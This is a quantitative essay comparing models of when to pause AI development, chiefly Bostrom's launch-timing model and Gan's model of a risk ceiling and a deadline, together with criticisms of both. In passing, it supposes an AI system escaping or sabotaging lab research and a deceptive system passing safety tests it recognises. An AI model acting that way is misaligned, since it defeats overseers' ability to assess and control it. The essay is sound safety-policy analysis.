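Suppose that AI speeds up 90 per cent of capability research tenfold, making capability research as a whole 5.3 times as fast, while safety research becomes 2.2 times as fast. Capability progress that used to take a year then takes about 2.3 months. In that time safety researchers do about as much work as they would have done in 5 months without AI. If AI had helped neither side, they would have had the full 12 months.

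A three-month pause in capability research adds about 6.5 units if safety researchers can keep using AI, which more than doubles the total. Before AI began to help, the same pause would have added 3 units to a total of 12. So AI's greater help to capability research is a reason to want a late pause, because the pause suspends that advantage while safety researchers still benefit from AI.

This depends on what stops. If a company also shuts off its strongest models, and safety researchers have to work without AI, the three months yield only 3 units. If some capabilities research continues, AI uplift makes it matter more. If a quarter of the work continued and progress fell in proportion, capabilities would still advance 1.3 times as fast as they did before AI helped. A ban on large training runs could allow this kind of partial progress, because researchers could keep using AI to look for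 better methods.

A company could also move AI agents from capability work to safety work during the pause. In this example, even an unlimited number of agents would raise the three-month total only from 6.5 to 7.5 units, because they don't help with the remaining 40 per cent of the work. Moving capability researchers too could add more, if they could design tests and check results. Extra compute could matter more than the example implies, because the example treats human time as the only limit. In Gan's scenario, extra compute more than doubles the growth of safety knowledge.

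A full stop also means that safety researchers don't get better assistants, though they can improve how they use existing models. A company that paused when AI could speed up 60 per cent of safety work would gain 2.2 units a month, and one that waited until it could speed up 80 per cent would gain 3.6. But the second company would also have built a more capable model, whose work would be harder to check and whose misalignment would be more dangerous.

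## Bostrom's model of fast development followed by a pause before launch

If a stronger model makes safety research more productive but is also more dangerous, developers might do best to build it quickly and then delay its launch while researchers make it safe. Bostrom (2026) models this idea mathematically in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and summarizes it as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He asks when to launch superintelligence (usually defined as AI that far surpasses people at almost everything), meaning put it to use on a large scale, if the aim is to give people alive today the longest and best lives.

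Given that aim, waiting does harm because people go on dying of disease and old age, which Bostrom expects superintelligence to be able to cure. He compares launching it to a risky operation on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but could die first.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model allows only two choices, launching now or never launching. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives people alive today 40 more years on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability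 $x$ of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{that is, if } x < 97\%.$$

The threshold is so high because a successful launch would add so many years of life. If it added only 20, taking life expectancy from 40 years to 60, launching would raise life expectancy overall only if the risk of failure were below a third.

### Waiting while people go on dying

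In the next version, the launch can be delayed while safety work reduces the risk, but a fraction $m = 1/40$ of people die each year. The calculation is easiest if life after a successful launch is so long that its exact length doesn't matter. If $P_0$ is the risk of launching today and $k$ is the rate at which safety work reduces it, the risk after $t$ years is $P = P_0 e^{-kt}$.

Waiting a little longer has a cost and a benefit. People die at the rate $m$, and each of them loses a very long life if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability $1-P$. In return, the risk of failure falls at the rate $kP$. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

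$$kP = m(1-P), \quad\text{which gives}\quad P^* = \frac{m}{k+m}.$$

Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, so that $k$ is about 0.69. It is then best to launch when the risk has fallen to 3.5 per cent, which takes about 2.5 years. If safety work goes four times as fast, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to 0.9 per cent, but that takes only 1.1 years.

With the same starting risk, launching immediately is also best if safety work reduces the risk by less than about 9.5 per cent a year, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the small gain in safety. The optimal wait is longest, at about 3.2 years, when the risk falls by roughly a quarter each year.

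Bostrom's own results keep life expectancy after launch at 1,400 years, which changes the waits only slightly when progress is fast:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
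| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

The death rate in these calculations, a constant one in 40 a year, is too high for short waits. It gives the right average lifespan but about three times too many deaths in the next few years, since most people alive today are not close to dying. Bostrom puts actual deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the 2.5-year wait in the example becomes a little over four years.

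Bostrom then adds assumptions about what people value. Discounting future years by 3 per cent a year reduces the benefit of a successful launch and so favours waiting. Assuming that life after launch is twice as good favours launching sooner. Letting each extra year matter less to someone who already has centuries ahead favours waiting again. When the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, adding these assumptions in turn changes the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years, then to zero, then to 1.1 years. When the risk halves each year, the best wait stays between 1.9 and 2.6 years. The model is therefore much less informative if safety progress is slow.

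### A burst of safety progress once AGI exists

To distinguish early months from late ones, Bostrom divides time into phases. Phase 1 is the period before anyone has a system capable of AGI, when researchers can only develop theory and study weaker systems. Phase 2 begins once such a system exists and lasts as long as its developers choose to hold it back.

He expects safety progress to jump at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can study the real system and get its help, and calls this jump a "safety windfall". They tackle the most promising problems first, so progress then slows. He splits Phase 2 into four parts to represent this:

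| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Fall over the phase |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1, before AGI | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% | 23% or 41% if it lasts five years |
| 2a, very fast progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 30% |
| 2b, fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| 2c, about the Phase 1 rate | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 23% or 41% |
| 2d, very slow progress | unlimited | 2% | no fixed total |

With these numbers, the 3.6 months of Phase 2a reduce the risk more than five years of Phase 1 would at the lower rate. The safety yield in the net-gain formula is 11 to 23 times as high in Phase 2a as in Phase 1, and about three to six times as high in Phase 2b as in Phase 1.

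Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. AI agents have succeeded at training out known failures, which suggests that a windfall is possible for problems where people can score the results. The windfall would be smaller if the hardest part of the work is deciding whether a system is safe.

Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year in both Phase 1 and Phase 2c. If the starting risk, meaning the risk of launching today, is 1 per cent, it is best to launch as soon as AGI arrives. The best pause is 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5 per cent, 9.4 months at 20 per cent, 1.3 years at 50 per cent and 5 years at 95 per cent. A long Phase 1 leaves less risk for the pause to reduce. If AGI is 20 years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then, the best pause is at most 3.6 months, even at a starting risk of 99 per cent.

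The assumed lengths of the phases largely determine these answers. Bostrom calculates the best pause for eight schedules and seven starting risks, and some pause is best in 44 of the 56 cases. In 32 of those 44, the pause ends after exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when phase 2a, 2b or 2c ends. So the model supports pausing for as long as safety progress is unusually fast, but we can't use it to estimate how long that will be.

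### Speeding up before the pause

Bostrom next lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well. In the five-year case with a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best plan is to skip Phase 1 and then pause for 1.3 years. Nobody could do that, and he accepts that the arrival of AGI is harder to influence than the pause after it. Still, the result shows that, in this model, it is better to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launch.

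The model can favour speeding up AI development even when the starting risk is extreme. If AGI is ten years away, the risk is 99 per cent and safety work reduces it by 5 per cent a year, the best launch date is 8.6 months after AGI would normally have arrived. A pause that short would miss part of phase 2b, so it is better to bring AGI forward by about seven months and add that time to the pause, making it 1.3 years long.

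Speeding up doesn't always make catastrophe less likely, though. In the five-year case with a starting risk of 20 per cent, developers who reach AGI on its normal date and pause for 9.4 months launch with a risk of 9.4 per cent. If they skip Phase 1 and pause for 1.3 years, the risk is 10.5 per cent. The second plan still scores higher in the model because the launch comes four and a half years sooner, and at the assumed death rate about a tenth of the people now alive would die in that time. Someone who wanted only to avoid catastrophe would keep all five years of Phase 1 and also pause for 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to 8.1 per cent.

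Faster development can reduce the risk if all the time saved goes into the pause. If the launch date stayed the same and the developers spent the whole period in Phase 2, the risk would be 8.3 per cent instead of 9.4, but they would have to hold back a finished system for almost six years. Anyone who wants faster progress now for the sake of safety needs some reason to believe that developers would wait that long.

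Bostrom's calculations also leave out catch-up, so the retained share is always 1 and an early pause can't reduce the total amount of safety work. The model supports valuing late months more, but not the claim that early delays backfire.

Another simplification is that all the danger from AI comes at launch, so in the model, holding an AGI system in a laboratory for a year carries no risk of catastrophe. This may make the late pause look better than it is. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch. A company might use the system to do AI research long before releasing it, and the system could escape or sabotage that research.

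The best pause is much shorter if waiting is itself dangerous. Suppose AGI already exists, launching it would carry a 20 per cent risk, and merely having it adds a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each month. The best pause then falls from 1.3 years to 3.6 months, because the slower progress of phase 2b no longer makes up for the danger of waiting. Bostrom also doubles the ordinary death rate during the pause, to represent a world that near-AGI systems have made more dangerous. In the five-year case, this cuts the best pause from 9.4 months to 3.6 months.

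### Letting tests decide when to launch

In the calculations so far, the developer knows exactly how dangerous the system is, but Bostrom also considers a developer who doesn't. When AGI first exists, the risk of launching it is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, with each value equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another 20 per cent. It fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a very dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes.

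The first test comes about two months into phase 2a. By then, safety work has reduced the average of the seven risks from 50 to 40 per cent. The developer should lower its risk estimate to 24 per cent if the system passes and raise it to 64 per cent if the system fails. It then decides whether to launch or to keep working until the next test.

Tests can make the pause longer or shorter. In one schedule, where AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, where AGI already exists, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the average risk rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. Both results are improvements in the model, because in the second schedule the benefit of spending less time holding back systems that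 are probably safe outweighs the added risk.

These tests are crude, but their results are assumed to reflect how dangerous the system is, which is generous. A deceptive system that recognised a test could pass it no matter how dangerous the system was, and each pass would bring the launch closer. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Objections about whose lives count

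The death rate matters so much because Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. If everyone dies, the model counts the years of life they lose but gives no value to the later generations who will never be born.

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, has almost the same structure but counts only whether humanity survives. The only risk of waiting is then that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1 per cent a year, this figure replaces the 2.5 per cent death rate in the formula. For a starting risk of 20 per cent that halves every year, the best wait rises from 2.5 years to about seven. If the risk falls by only 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from about five months to 29 years.

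Even a modest concern for later generations could justify a long wait. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those who come after them. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 to 6 per cent. Eleven years is the longest wait this sacrifice allows, and such people might choose a shorter one. Still, the calculation shows that in Bostrom's own terms, another decade of safety work would reduce existing people's life expectancy by a fairly small proportion.

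The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's model takes too narrow a view of what living people want. Many of them care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss. Bostrom says he has left other moral views for later work, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets him disown a reckless conclusion after publishing the case for it.

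Bostrom answered similar criticisms from readers online. He wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may form part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He agreed that caring about one's children is a reason to wait, but added that caring about one's parents is a reason to hurry. On consent, he argued that a patient can decide whether to have an operation and still want someone to work out the risks. These are fair defences of doing the calculation, but they don't make its answer a guide to policy for anyone who gives weight to humanity's survival. Bostrom says he has set aside the analysis such a person would need.

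Another objection concerns a footnote to the paper, which says that the probability of doom can also be read as the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A commenter pointed out that, under the go/no-go model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this horrifying. Yet a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone seems even worse to someone who cares about the future, because it probably leaves no survivors to have descendants.

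Bostrom replied that the 97 per cent figure shows only when life expectancy goes up, not that the risk is acceptable. He also sees a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing technology to advance. The comparison still exposes a weakness of average life expectancy, which can rise a great deal even when nearly everyone ends up worse off.

The same commenter argued that the model would postpone the launch forever, because if a three-year wait is optimal today, and people still have an average of 40 years left to live a year from now, a three-year wait will be optimal again. This objection is wrong as long as safety work continues. The level of risk at which launching is optimal stays the same while the actual risk falls, so the remaining wait gets shorter. Bostrom does worry about endless postponement, but because the people in charge may always be young and healthy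 enough to prefer waiting.

Other readers asked why only superintelligence should be able to extend life. Bostrom considers a sharp fall in the death rate when AGI arrives, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. In the five-year case with a starting risk of 80 per cent, such a fall lengthens the best pause from 2.2 to 7.4 years, or to 22 years if people also discount the future less. He agreed in his replies that better medicine would justify waiting longer. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might provide it, and saw this as another reason to pause as late as possible.

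### How a pause could backfire

The model assumes that someone can choose the dates freely and carry out the plan well. Bostrom doesn't believe this and lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He gives no probabilities for them, so they don't affect his numbers.

Some risks of a pause depend on timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. People may also ignore later warnings if campaigners' calls for a pause go unheeded and no catastrophe follows. A pause can also build up an overhang and deprive society of the chance to get used to weaker AI. And it prolongs exposure to existing dangers, including those that better AI could have reduced.

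Other harms come from how governments or companies carry out the pause. Badly designed rules could create paperwork without reducing the risk. Development could move to secret projects or less careful countries, and an exemption for national security could move it into the military. Countries might cheat on an agreement, or accuse each other of cheating until a conflict starts. Enforcement could require a dangerous amount of state power, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

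Bostrom also fears that a pause, or the campaign for one, could do political harm. Arguing for a pause draws attention to the strategic value of AI, which could intensify competition between countries. The campaign might radicalise some of its supporters, and AI companies might respond by sidelining their own safety researchers. If a pause caused a recession, people might come to see the world as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth.

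One reader called most of the list straw men, arguing that a pause that lets development continue elsewhere is not a pause, and that by 2026 a pause was no longer likely to come too early. The first point is fair if the ban is perfectly enforced, but policymakers have to consider the pause they are likely to get. The second depends on how close AGI is, and even a pause in 2026 would be early by Bostrom's standard, since he would ideally wait until a system capable of AGI exists.

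Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses up part of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months long. That might cover the 3.6 months of phase 2a, but little of the year of fast progress he expects afterward.

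## A model that places a pause between a risk ceiling and a deadline

A developer that pauses on its own can do so only until a rival catches up. Gan works out whether such a short pause could keep the hazard within a fixed monthly limit, the *risk ceiling*, for the rest of takeoff, and when the pause would have to start. The *deadline* is the longest delay the developer can allow itself. It applies at every level of capability, because a rival could overtake at any of them.

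Both limits come from proposals for US regulation. Lifland and colleagues suggest capping the existential risk from each company at, for example, 1 per cent a month. They put the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Gan therefore allows a delay of 12 months and calls this the lead.

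### Development at full speed

Gan's model starts from a baseline with no slowdown, in which AI goes from the Automated Coder to TED-AI in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and by the end, better models make research ten times as fast for the same compute. Together, these changes raise research speed 28-fold, so AI covers the second half of the distance in the last three months.

The hazard grows even faster, from 0.0047 a month to 1.20. At that final rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 70 per cent. Over the whole period, the chance is 75 per cent.

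Since the path begins at the Automated Coder, even the earliest pause in the model comes much later than the early pauses people argued about in 2023, so the model can't be used to settle that argument.

Gan measures the knowledge gained from safety research by how much it reduces the logarithm of the hazard, so a gain of 0.69 halves all later hazard. At full speed, with 5 per cent of compute going to safety, researchers gain 0.086 a month, which removes 8.3 per cent of later hazard. If the company stops capability research and gives the freed chips to safety researchers, the gain rises to 0.186 a month.

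Gan bases these rates on a guess by Lifland and colleagues that a system of risk assessments and caps could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and calculates the rate of safety progress that would produce the same fall. All the results below therefore depend on a guess about a policy somewhat different from a pause.

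### Conditions for a pause that works

Suppose a developer stops capability research once, gives the freed chips to safety researchers, and later resumes along its original path. For the pause to respect both limits, it must

- start before the hazard passes the ceiling,
- last long enough to keep the hazard under the ceiling after development resumes, and
- be no longer than the lead.

A pause must start before the hazard passes the ceiling. A later pause may still prevent a catastrophe, but it can't undo the breach. If the hazard is under the ceiling when the pause starts, it stays there during the pause, because step hazard stops and new safety knowledge reduces the remaining hazard.

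The shortest sufficient pause starting at time $t$ is

$$\delta_{\min}(t)=\max_{u\ge t}\;\frac{\ln[\lambda(u)/\bar c\,]}{m(t)\,R(t,u)}$$

where

- $\lambda(u)$ is the hazard at a later point $u$ on the path if there is no pause,
- $\bar c$ is the ceiling,
- $m(t)$ is the safety knowledge gained in one month of the pause, and
- $R(t,u)$ is the fraction of that knowledge that still works on the models at point $u$.

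The numerator is the reduction in log hazard needed at the later point, or zero if the hazard there is already under the ceiling. The denominator is the protection that one month of the pause still provides at that point. The pause has to be long enough for the point that requires the longest pause, which is usually the end of takeoff.

For example, suppose the hazard would later reach 4 per cent a month and the ceiling is 1 per cent. The pause must cut the hazard to a quarter of what it would have been, a log reduction of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If each month of early pausing leaves 0.05 of protection at that later point, the pause must last $1.39/0.05$, or about 28 months. If each month of late pausing leaves 0.20, about seven months are enough. With a 12-month lead, only the late pause fits, and it works only if the hazard hasn't already passed 1 per cent when the pause starts.

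The denominator is how much protection one more month of delay adds at each stage. It is the safety yield from the net-gain formula, counting only work that still applies to later models. The reduction needed by the end of takeoff is the same whenever the pause starts, so if a month of delay adds four times as much protection late in takeoff as it does early, a late pause can be a quarter as long as an early one.

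In the same example, a 12-month pause is long enough only once each month of it leaves at least $1.39/12$, or 0.116, of protection. If safety research becomes that productive in month 8 and the hazard passes the ceiling in month 10, the developer can start the pause at any time in those two months. If the hazard instead passes the ceiling in month 7, no start date works, because before then the pause would have to be longer than the lead, and afterwards the hazard is already above the ceiling.

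### How much room the lead allows

Gan sets the ceiling on the hazard at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies. At full speed the hazard passes this ceiling in month 13.1, so a pause would have to start by then, at least five months before TED-AI.

A 12-month pause of this kind is too short to keep the hazard under that ceiling. The final hazard of 1.20 has to fall by a factor of 24, a log reduction of 3.19, which takes 17.2 months at 0.186 a month. The start date makes no difference because Gan's main scenario assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout takeoff and that its results never go out of date.

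Gan also tries a version in which the safety yield triples over takeoff and half of any knowledge gained at the start is useless by the end. An immediate pause would then have to last 35.5 months. If the pause starts as late as possible, soon after month 13, the formula gives about 18 months. Waiting almost halves the necessary pause, but the pause is still about 50% longer than the lead.

Looser ceilings do leave room for a 12-month pause in this version:

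| Ceiling on monthly hazard | Pause needed if it starts at once | Start months that work | Best of these | Fall in chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0492 | 35.5 months | none | – | – |
| 0.15 | 23.5 months | 13.5 to 15.8 | 13.5 | 43.2 points |
| 0.30 | 16.0 months | 8.5 to 16.7 | 9.2 | 47.9 points |
| 0.50 | 10.5 months | 0 to 17.2 | 9.2 | 47.9 points |

A hazard of 0.15 means a 14 per cent chance of catastrophe in a month, which hardly anyone would call safe. Even so, the developer would have little more than two months to start the pause.

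Other industries have far stricter limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), UK nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Halving the ceiling in Gan's main scenario adds 3.7 months to the pause, so bringing the final hazard down to 1 in 10,000 a year would take more than five years. The Automated Coder would already exceed that limit before the pause began. Lifland also thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

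### The start that lowers total risk most

A pause that fails to keep the ceiling can still greatly reduce the total risk. To find the best start by that measure, Gan compares what a month of waiting protects with the danger it adds:

$$\text{value of a month} = mA - w$$

Here $m$ is the safety knowledge gained in the month, $A$ is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and $w$ is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model while development is paused. This assumes that all the knowledge carries over to later models and that the developer resumes the same path after the pause.

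At the start of takeoff, a one-month pause that moves the freed chips to safety research removes about 0.255 of cumulative hazard, out of a total of 1.386. The value of a pause then falls steadily and turns negative at month 16.7, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. If all of the company's chips serve customers during the pause, the value turns negative earlier, at month 14.8.

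So when a month of safety research yields the same amount throughout takeoff, an earlier pause is better. This conclusion can change if safety research becomes more productive or its early results go out of date. For a 12-month pause with the freed chips in safety research, Gan finds:

| Safety yield at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that survives takeoff | Best start | Fall in chance of catastrophe, immediate start | Fall, best start |
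|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same as at the start | all | month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | all | month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | half | month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | half | month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripling the yield isn't enough by itself to justify waiting, because an early pause protects against more of the hazard. When early knowledge also goes out of date, the best time to pause is the middle of takeoff, but waiting until then gains only about three percentage points. In all four cases, pausing at all matters much more than choosing the best month.

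A threefold rise is modest compared with what others expect. In Bostrom's illustration, the yield is 11 to 23 times as high just after AGI as before it. Lifland and colleagues, whose judgements Gan uses for the calibration, also think time is much more valuable late in takeoff. A steeper rise would strengthen the case for waiting. I'd treat the preference for pausing at the Automated Coder as little more than a consequence of assuming a flat or gently rising yield.

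### Setting the rule before anyone knows the yield

A regulator has to choose a rule without knowing how productive safety research will be. Gan proposes planning for the lowest productivity that the regulator can't rule out, because a pause that keeps risk within the ceiling at that productivity also does so at any higher productivity.

In some cases, no policy can keep both the risk ceiling and the deadline. Without any safety knowledge, merely having the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of the company's compute, which makes about 17 months in total. With a 12-month delay, takeoff lasts 30 months, which is too short if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted estimate.

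A more drastic pause works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the estimate. The company gives all its compute to safety research for a year, then develops AI along the original path with one eighth of its compute in capability research and the rest still in safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months, a loss of 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. The chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent if productivity is at that minimum and 2 per cent if it matches the estimate.

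If better evidence lets the regulator rule out any productivity below the fitted estimate, 7.5 months of safety research before development resumes is enough to keep the promise, and the loss falls sharply, to 4.1 per cent. For values between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor prove that none exists.

A pause of fixed length ends on a known date, but nobody knows how much risk will remain. Under a risk ceiling, the company has to keep slowing down until the hazard is low enough, so the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's simulated company arrives 25 months late if that research is half as productive as estimated, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive.

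Such a long delay can increase the risk. When Gan sets the full-speed risk at 75 per cent in every case, the ceiling raises the risk by 20 percentage points if productivity is a quarter of the estimate, because the company spends so long with dangerous models. A fixed 12-month pause early in takeoff, with the freed chips used for safety research, lowers the risk by about 20 points.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that can change its rule as it learns. In the model, people learn about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and the company developing it may care too little about harm to others. The rule that does best in the worst case is a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, adjusted as evidence arrives. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. This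 regulator is unsure whether the technology is dangerous, while Gan's is unsure how well safety research works, so the result doesn't transfer directly to Gan's model. But it is a reason to review a pause while it is under way instead of fixing its whole course at the start.

A company can also increase safety research without delaying AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same risk model to examine moving chips from customers to safety research while capability research continues as usual. If the company makes most of this shift early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service during takeoff. This 24-point fall is much smaller than the 60-point fall from a year's pause in the main scenario, but moving the chips uses up none of the company's lead.

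### Assumptions about catch-up and measurement

The feasibility test assumes that the company doesn't catch up after the pause. Its compute quadruples during a year-long pause, so it can then follow the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it went back to using half, it would reach TED-AI only 5.2 months late, which is a retained share of 0.43. A rule based on Gan's test would therefore have to limit capability research after the pause as well.

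Catching up after a pause can lower risk in Gan's model, because a faster company spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points when the company then resumes with half its compute in capability research. The same pause raises the chance if it starts after month 12.8. The benefit of catching up depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the danger each month, catching up could increase risk.

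Enforcing a ceiling also requires measuring the hazard accurately enough, and AI companies are far from being able to do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of them expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. Most rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do but not the monthly chance of catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues admit that risk assessment is subjective and expect companies to put pressure on the assessors.

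Errors in estimating the hazard would matter most near the latest possible start for the pause, because the hazard is rising quickly by then. On Gan's full-speed path, it roughly triples between months 13.1 and 15.8, so assessors who put it at a third of its true value would miss the latest start by almost three months.

The feasibility results depend less on the assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the full-speed risk is lower and the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion, the minimum productivities of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same. A 36-month takeoff lowers them only to 0.50 and 0.59. But Gan assumes the danger ends at TED-AI. If it continued afterwards, knowledge gained late in takeoff would protect people for longer, and late delays would be worth more.

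The model represents the rival only as a fixed limit on delay, so the rival can't respond to the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines whether rivals would keep an agreement to stop together.

### A limit on risk instead of a trade-off

Bostrom weighs the danger of launching AI against the lives it could save. Gan instead sets a ceiling on risk and looks for policies that stay under it, reporting the cost to customers separately without converting it into risk. This avoids deciding how many years of better medicine would justify a given chance of catastrophe, but somebody still has to choose the ceiling.

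A monthly ceiling can also be a misleading guide to total risk. In the main scenario, an immediate 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, yet it fails the test because the hazard exceeds the ceiling near the end. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would pass despite a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan notes that a limit on cumulative hazard would control the total directly. Under such a limit, a regulator could accept a short period of higher hazard late in takeoff if an earlier pause had made the whole path safer.

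## How the value of each month changes with the length of the delay

The thirtieth month of a delay is probably worth less than the first, although the net-gain formula values every month at a given stage equally. In Gan's main scenario, researchers remove about 17 per cent of the remaining hazard in each month of a pause. At that rate, the first month of a pause at the start of takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points, and the thirtieth by about 0.1.

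If risk falls steeply at first and then levels off, a short pause provides most of the safety benefit of a long one. A developer could pause late, when safety research is most productive, and might finish before a rival caught up. But if risk hardly falls until researchers have solved nearly all of their problems, a short pause achieves little at any stage. Only a long delay would help, and it would be hard to fit into the last few months before the automation threshold.

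### Why the first months might be worth most

Bostrom's model assumes that the returns to a pause diminish. They may also diminish simply because nobody knows how hard the problem is. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt shows this in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He imagines a problem that people solve once they have put in enough work, though they can't say even roughly how much that is. If $x$ is the least work that might be enough and $y$ is the most, he suggests treating each doubling between them as equally likely to bring success:

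$$\text{chance of success by } z = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

Suppose that learning to control very capable AI would take somewhere between three months and eight years of steady work, and that each doubling of the time spent within that range adds equally to the chance of success. Eight years is five doublings of three months, so each doubling adds 20 percentage points. The chance of success is 20 per cent after six months, 40 per cent after a year and 60 per cent after two years. One more month adds about 5 points at month 6, but about 1 point at month 30.

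A delay of a given length is also worth more when takeoff is fast, because researchers would otherwise have had less time. Six extra months add 20 points if takeoff would otherwise have lasted six months, and 6 points if it would have lasted two years.

One participant in an online debate about pausing AI used the same reasoning to argue for modest delays, saying that stretching takeoff from six months to a year would do as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty and would be far easier. The participant suspected that returns diminish even faster, because more time adds nothing once a problem is solved and because even a short pause gives people time to prepare.

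The doubling rule is meant for problems people know very little about, and sometimes they know enough to improve on it. When covid appeared, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made no noticeable difference, because nobody could vaccinate billions of people for that amount. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a large difference. Building secure data centres and negotiating treaties also take some minimum amount of time, so the first months spent on them may produce nothing usable.

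### When several problems all need solving

Another participant in the debate wanted a pause lasting decades and gave three reasons why later months might be worth more than earlier ones. The question was whether the curve of risk against time is convex or concave. The participants called diminishing returns concave and increasing returns convex.

The main argument for growing returns is that people may have to solve several problems, and that failing at any one would ruin the outcome. If there are four independent problems and each is solved with probability $p$, the chance of solving them all is $p^4$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 7 percentage points to that chance, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 25.

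That comparison exaggerates how much better the later months are, because the second improvement is harder to make. If each problem's chance of failure halves every year, $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.6 in about four months but takes a year to go from 0.8 to 0.9. The overall chance of success then rises by 1.7 percentage points a month during the first improvement and 2.1 during the second.

Growing returns become much more important when there are many problems. The table gives the chance of solving all of them if each starts with a 50 per cent chance of failure that halves every year:

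| Length of delay | One problem | Four problems | Ten problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 75% | 32% | 6% |
| 2 years | 88% | 59% | 26% |
| 3 years | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| 4 years | 97% | 88% | 73% |

With ten problems, the third year of delay adds more than four times as much as the first. But returns eventually diminish. With $n$ problems, they peak when each problem has a $1/n$ chance of failure and fall after that.

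The number of problems also affects what a campaigner should ask for. Suppose the campaigner can either secure a one-year delay for certain or try for a four-year delay and risk getting none. With one problem, trying for four years is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 53 per cent. That threshold falls to 31 per cent with four problems and 8 per cent with ten.

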